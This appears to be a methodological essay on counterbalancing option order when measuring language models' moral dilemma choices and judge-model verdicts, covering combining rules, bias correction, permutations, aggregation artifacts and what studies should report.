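Survey researchers usually counterbalance by showing each respondent one order, picked at random. AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, advises against randomizing options that form a natural sequence, such as months, and recommends keeping "none of the above" at the end.

When half of respondents see each of two option orders, the overall result is the midpoint of the results for the two orders. If 60% of people choose to file the report when that option comes first and 52% when it comes last, the overall result is about 56%. For questions that let people select several answers, Pew Research Center (2019) measured an average order effect of 3 percentage points across 21 of its surveys, so a single fixed order could noticeably distort such results.

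A pollster needs only the total, so it doesn't matter that each person's own answer still includes whatever effect the order had on it.

Researchers who study models often need a label for each dilemma, for example to compare the model's verdict with the human majority's. They can get one by asking about each dilemma in both orders, each time in a new conversation. This also ensures that both orders are used equally often. Otherwise, a faulty program can leave them uneven, as happened with Takemoto's self-driving car dilemmas.

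### One dilemma under six rules

Once a model has answered in both orders, researchers still have to combine the answers. Suppose it files the report on the shoplifting friend with probability 0.9 when filing comes first and 0.3 when it comes last. The table shows how often each rule would produce each label:

| Rule | File | Don't file | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, filing first | 90% | 10% | 0% |
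| One answer, filing last | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| One answer, random order | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| One answer in each order, which must agree | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| One answer in each order, coin toss if they disagree | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Average the two probabilities and take the likelier course | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two answers agree on filing with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and on not filing with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If researchers compare the model's more likely answer in each order instead of single draws, the two always disagree and the dilemma is left undecided. Settling disagreements with a coin toss means asking the question twice, but it gives the same odds as asking once in a random order.

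The differences add up over a large set. Imagine 1,000 dilemmas in which one course keeps a moral rule and the other breaks it. The model always keeps the rule in 400 of them and always breaks it in 200. The other 400 resemble the shoplifting case: the model keeps the rule with probability 0.9 when that course comes first and 0.3 when it comes last. Its average is 0.6, so it leans toward keeping the rule in 800 dilemmas altogether. These are the labels to expect:

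| Rule | Keep | Break | Undecided | Labels against the model's lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeping course always first | 760 | 240 | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-keeping course always last | 520 | 480 | 0 | 280 |
| Random order | 640 | 360 | 0 | 160 |
| Both orders must agree | 508 | 228 | 264 | 28 |
| Average the probabilities | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The first row does well only because its order happens to push the model the way it already leans. Random order fairly estimates how often the model keeps the rule over both orders (64%), but 160 of the individual labels are wrong. Requiring agreement produces few wrong labels but leaves about a quarter of the dilemmas undecided. These are all close cases, which are often the ones a moral study is about. Dropping them would also raise the share of labels that keep the rule from 64% to 69%.

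Averaging looks perfect here because the table assumes that the researchers know the probabilities. If they estimate them from repeated answers, they need roughly 20 answers in each order to get the shoplifting label right 95% of the time. If they randomize the order for each question, they need about 65 answers in total instead of 40, because chance differences in how often each order comes up add noise. Repeating the question with filing always last would never help, because the estimate would only get closer to 0.3.

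### Why averaging keeps the direction of the stance

The curve Huang fitted to models' choices shows when averaging over the two orders works. In it, the probability of choosing an option is *p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) when the option comes first and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*) when it comes last, where θ is the stance, *m* the susceptibility and *s* the transition width.

The average is above one half when *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 is positive. Since 1 − σ(*x*) = σ(−*x*), this can be rewritten as:

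*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) − σ((*m* − θ) / *s*)

σ is strictly increasing, so the right-hand side is positive exactly when θ + *m* > *m* − θ, that is, when θ > 0. The average therefore falls on the same side of one half as the stance, however strong the pull is.

Counterbalancing preserves the strength of the preference less well. In the shoplifting example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 correspond to θ/*s* = 0.68 and *m*/*s* = 1.52. Without any pull from order, the model would file the report with probability σ(0.68) = 0.66, but the average is 0.60. A stronger pull brings the average closer to one half, so the more sensitive a model is to order, the more the average understates its preference.

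The proof also requires the pull to be equal and opposite in the two orders. Suppose coming first adds 0.1 to the case for filing but 0.3 to the case for talking to the friend. The average then favours filing only if θ is above (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, so a weaker preference for filing is measured as a preference for talking. This could happen if the first option gets more attention and attention helps one course of action more than the other.

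A different problem arises at temperature 0, where each probability is in effect either 0 or 1. If a model's preference between filing and talking is weaker than its pull toward the first option, it chooses whichever comes first, so filing averages exactly 0.5 across the two orders. Asking again doesn't help, because the answers don't change.

Yin and colleagues therefore argue that neither averaging nor randomising the order is enough to reveal a fragile preference. A random order only randomises which option benefits from the bias, and a majority vote over both orders ends in a tie. Position effects remained when they let the models answer "tie". Their main remedy, repeating the question at a higher temperature, still averages over both orders, so their objection to averaging applies to deterministic answers. Averaging a model's token probabilities, when they are available, also avoids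 the tie.

They also suggest having a person review the decision when the order effect is strong. That seems sensible for a system that makes decisions, but a study of a model's own moral views can't replace the model's answer with a person's.

### Judging the judges

Order swapping became common through work on *judge models*, language models that compare other models' replies. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score pairs of replies to 80 questions. The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B, a small model, still beat ChatGPT 2.5% of the time when Vicuna's replies came first and 82.5% when they came second.

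*Balanced position calibration* scores each reply in both positions and averages the scores. Its developers compared it with repeated sampling at the same cost, without balancing the order. Six unbalanced samples from GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 60.9% of the questions, against 62.5% for three samples in each order. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Didenko and colleagues cite this as evidence that counterbalancing is the better use of a fixed budget. It probably is, but with 80 questions the gains amount to about one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

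Sending the 20% of questions with the most inconsistent verdicts to human annotators produced a larger gain, raising GPT-4's agreement to 73.8%. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the same annotators had supplied the answers that counted as correct.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced a stricter rule, under which a reply wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and the result is otherwise a tie. They described random placement as a more aggressive alternative that works at a large scale. On pairs of deliberately similar replies, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time and an early Claude model 23.8%, so the rule would turn about a third of GPT-4's verdicts and three quarters of Claude's into ties.

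The strict rule still leaves many comparisons undecided. In *FiRE* (2026), which evaluates translations, Mistral-Large-Instruct was consistent on 61% to 71% of comparisons, depending on what it judged. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) instead adds up each reply's scores from both orders and picks a winner at random if the totals are equal.

According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a tie under the strict rule means that the judge can't confidently tell which reply is better. This is often a useful result for judges, since two replies can be equally good. In a moral study, a tie could mean indifference, a weak preference that order overturned, or a position lock, so it would be a mistake to call every tie "no preference".

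Recent evidence is mixed on how much judges still need counterbalancing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models and concluded that position bias is now negligible, with a difference of at most 0.04 between the shares of verdicts for the first and second reply. But the test used 50 pairs of identical replies and let the judges call a tie. Zheng and colleagues had found that judges with a strong position bias always called identical replies a tie, so this test would have missed their bias.

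*BayesJudge* (2026) found large order effects on real summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order. It chose the later summary both times in 794 of them and the earlier summary both times in only one. Haiku also favoured the last answer in Huang's moral dilemmas, though the two tasks are different enough that this may be a coincidence.

### Estimating the pull and subtracting it

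Instead of asking every question in both orders, researchers can estimate a model's pull from some questions and remove it from the rest. *DIAL* (2026) describes one family of methods based on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every option a strength and predicts choices from the differences. Davidson and Beaver added an order term to it in 1977:

log-odds of choosing *i* over *j*, with *i* first = strength of *i* − strength of *j* + δ

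δ is the advantage an option gets from coming first. It is added to the log-odds of choosing *i* when *i* is first and subtracted when *j* is first. In the shoplifting case, the log-odds of filing are 2.20 when filing is listed first and −0.85 when it is listed last. δ is half the difference, 1.52, and the midpoint, 0.68, gives a 66% probability of filing, the same as Huang's curve.

Correction for *label preferences* works similarly. If a model gives the letter A extra probability whatever the options are, its odds of answering A are the odds based on content multiplied by a constant. In the 2024 study that traced answer biases to letters, a different Zheng and colleagues proposed estimating the letter preference without knowing the correct answers and removing it when the model answers. Researchers can estimate the preference by running a small share of the questions in several arrangements,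 or by giving the model a prompt with no real content and seeing which letter it favours.

Suppose option A in the shoplifting question is "File the report", and the model chooses it with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If we estimate from other questions that the letter A multiplies the odds by 4.6, the corrected odds of filing are 9 / 4.6, or about 2 to 1. With this correction, we need to ask the question in only one order.

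Subtracting a constant to correct for position works reliably only if the position effect is about the same in every question. Haiku's errors in *BayesJudge* nearly all went in one direction, so subtracting a constant should correct many of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts, of which 68 favoured the later summary, 38 favoured the earlier one and 36 fitted neither pattern, so no single constant could correct them all. Researchers also can't safely apply an estimate from one format to another, because the position effect changed with the labels in several of the models Huang tested.

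The correction also requires token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide, according to Didenko and colleagues. Removing the letters is simpler, but in the figures they give from the 2024 study, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on a general-knowledge test and 7.0 points on a common-sense test. These losses are weak evidence about moral questions, which usually have no agreed answer.

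*JudgeLM* (2023) dismisses judging each pair of replies twice, once in each order, as a compromise that doesn't make the judge more reliable. Instead, it trains a judge on examples with the replies in both orders. This may produce a better judge, but it is no use for measuring an existing model's moral views, because the training could change them.

### More than two options

Two options have two possible orders, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so *full permutation*, which uses every order, soon becomes impractical. *Cyclic permutation* requires only as many versions as there are options. Each version moves the first option of the previous one to the end, so that across all versions every option appears once in every position.

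Rotation puts each option in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance which option comes right before it. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, option B immediately follows A three times and never immediately precedes it. If a harsh option makes the next one look mild, rotation doesn't remove that advantage. Adding the same rotations in reverse balances which of two neighbouring options comes first, but doubles the number of orders to run.

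*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how much exact balance matters. Six open models scored texts on a five-point scale with a written description of each score. They scored each text ten times, using ten balanced orders of the scale, ten random orders, or one fixed order repeated. In 10 of 12 comparisons, balanced and random orders agreed with human ratings about equally well. Balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than the fixed order did in 8 of 12, mainly for models with a strong position bias.

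For the models that benefited, using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from using all ten, and using five gave about 85%. A few random orders therefore seem to be enough for a long list of moral options, at least for totals. With two options, there is little reason to choose the order at random, since asking in both orders adds only one question.

### What a balanced average can hide

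A balanced percentage is compatible with a wide range of underlying preferences. If a model answers consistently for the rule-keeping course in a share *c* of the dilemmas and flips in a share *F*, its balanced score is:

balanced share = *c* + *F* / 2

The model may lean toward keeping the rule in anywhere from none to all of the flipped dilemmas, so the true share could be up to half the flip rate above or below the balanced share. A model with a balanced share of 55% and a flip rate of 50% might favour the rule in as few as 30% of the dilemmas or as many as 80%. With a flip rate of 4%, the range would be only 53% to 57%.

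*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* gives an extreme example of a position effect hidden by averaging. Models judged whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, with the sentences shown in both orders. In one result, the probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average of 0.50 looks perfectly neutral, although position decided the answer. The paper therefore reports the result for each order separately.

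In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, option order flipped 7.8% of items but barely moved the overall abstention rate. Even that small movement could change whether the model passed a threshold set in advance, which required it to abstain on at least 93% of ambiguous questions about social groups. Across ten random assignments of option order, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the model failed eight times and passed twice. The result varied mostly because the threshold happened to lie very close to the model's average, which a published "pass" or "fail" would not have revealed.

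### Rankings that exist only in the average

Averaging can also create a ranking that appears in none of the separate results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, which covered six levels of severity in both orders. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking of the seven kinds of wrongdoing, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The paper calls this an *aggregation artifact*.

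An invented example with three wrongs shows how it can happen. The numbers are the probability that the model judges the first wrong in each pair to be worse:

| Pair | One order | Opposite order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A against C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In the first order, A ranks worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so the rankings form a cycle. The opposite order reverses the cycle. Yet the averages over the two orders rank A as the worst, then B, then C.

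The warning is sound, but a mismatch between the average and every separate set is weaker evidence than it seems. Seven wrongs can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and changing one close verdict can change the ranking, so a model with a real, stable ranking and a little noise in each set could easily show the same mismatch. The average combined different descriptions of wrongdoing as well as different orders, so order can't be the only cause.

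The average may reflect a real difference in how serious the examples were. Human raters considered the examples of physical harm more serious than the examples of disloyalty at every level of severity, which could explain why four models agreed on both ends of the ranking. But the average can't show that a model applies this ranking whenever it judges two wrongs, because that requires checking the separate sets.

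### Biases that remain after the orders are balanced

Averaging answers across "yes or no" and "no or yes" corrects only for the order of the two words. Huang's questions came in opposed pairs, so a consistent respondent would answer "yes" to half of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" to only about 30%, even after averaging the two orders. The remaining gap comes from the model's bias toward the word "no".

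Asking about both approval and opposition cancels that preference when the aim is to estimate the model's stance. It also cancels verdict attachment, the tendency to affirm or reject any proposal. A study that uses only the question "Do you approve?" will include this tendency in its results, no matter how carefully it balances the printed order, the letters and the words.

The ordinary yes-no test can miss verdict attachment, as it did with GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang therefore concludes that balance is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends repeating the test with neutral labels that stand for "yes" and "no".

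### Answers in the model's own words

Another approach is to remove the answer options. Huang let models state their decisions freely, then had a second model transcribe them. The second model could also record that a reply had made no clear choice.

Using models to transcribe the decision in each reply worked well on 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Two transcribing models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and both found a clear decision in 97.5%. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether the reply had committed to a course of action, and they never recorded opposite decisions. Reordering the transcriber's own options, replacing its labels or repeating the request did not reverse any clear decision.

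High agreement between transcribers shows that the replies were clear, but the decisions in them may still depend on order because the prompt has to describe one course of action before the other. Researchers who use free text should swap the descriptions too. The combining rules above apply to the transcribed decisions just as they do to letter choices.

The method needs at least one extra model call per reply, or two if a second transcriber is used as a check, and the replies are longer than a single letter. It also relies on another model, which can make mistakes, for part of the measurement. Huang's human check covered only difficult cases, and a single author did the coding. A larger human-labelled sample would make it possible to correct the results numerically for the transcriber's errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for a judge's errors using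 a small human-labelled set.

The 1% to 2% of replies with no clear decision need their own category. Forcing them into one of the two courses of action would bring back the problem that free text was meant to avoid.

### What a study should report

The Journalist's Resource reports that members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative must publish their questions in the order they asked them, along with the answer options. Model studies could follow this precedent by publishing the full prompt for every version, including the labels and the order of the options.

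Studies should report results separately for each order. "0.9 when first, 0.3 when last" is much more informative than the average, 0.6, and takes little more space. Studies should also report the flip rate, with a baseline for how often answers change when the same order is repeated, and explain how they combined the orders. They should state how many items ended as ties, refusals or unreadable replies, and whether they dropped those items.

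The model's exact version, the test dates, the temperature and the number of answers per item all affect how reliable the figures are. If the model could reason, how much it actually reasoned matters more than the effort setting, since some of Huang's models rarely reasoned at low effort.

Margins of error should reflect the number of dilemmas. A thousand answers to one dilemma give a precise estimate for that dilemma but almost no information about others, so Didenko and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty from each dilemma's average. In this calculation, Huang's 1.35 million trials count as only 18 dilemmas.

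The most useful data to release are the answers to every item in every order. Other researchers can then apply a different rule, look for flips that cancelled out, or check whether an averaged ranking appears in any of the separate sets, without paying to rerun a model that the provider may have changed.
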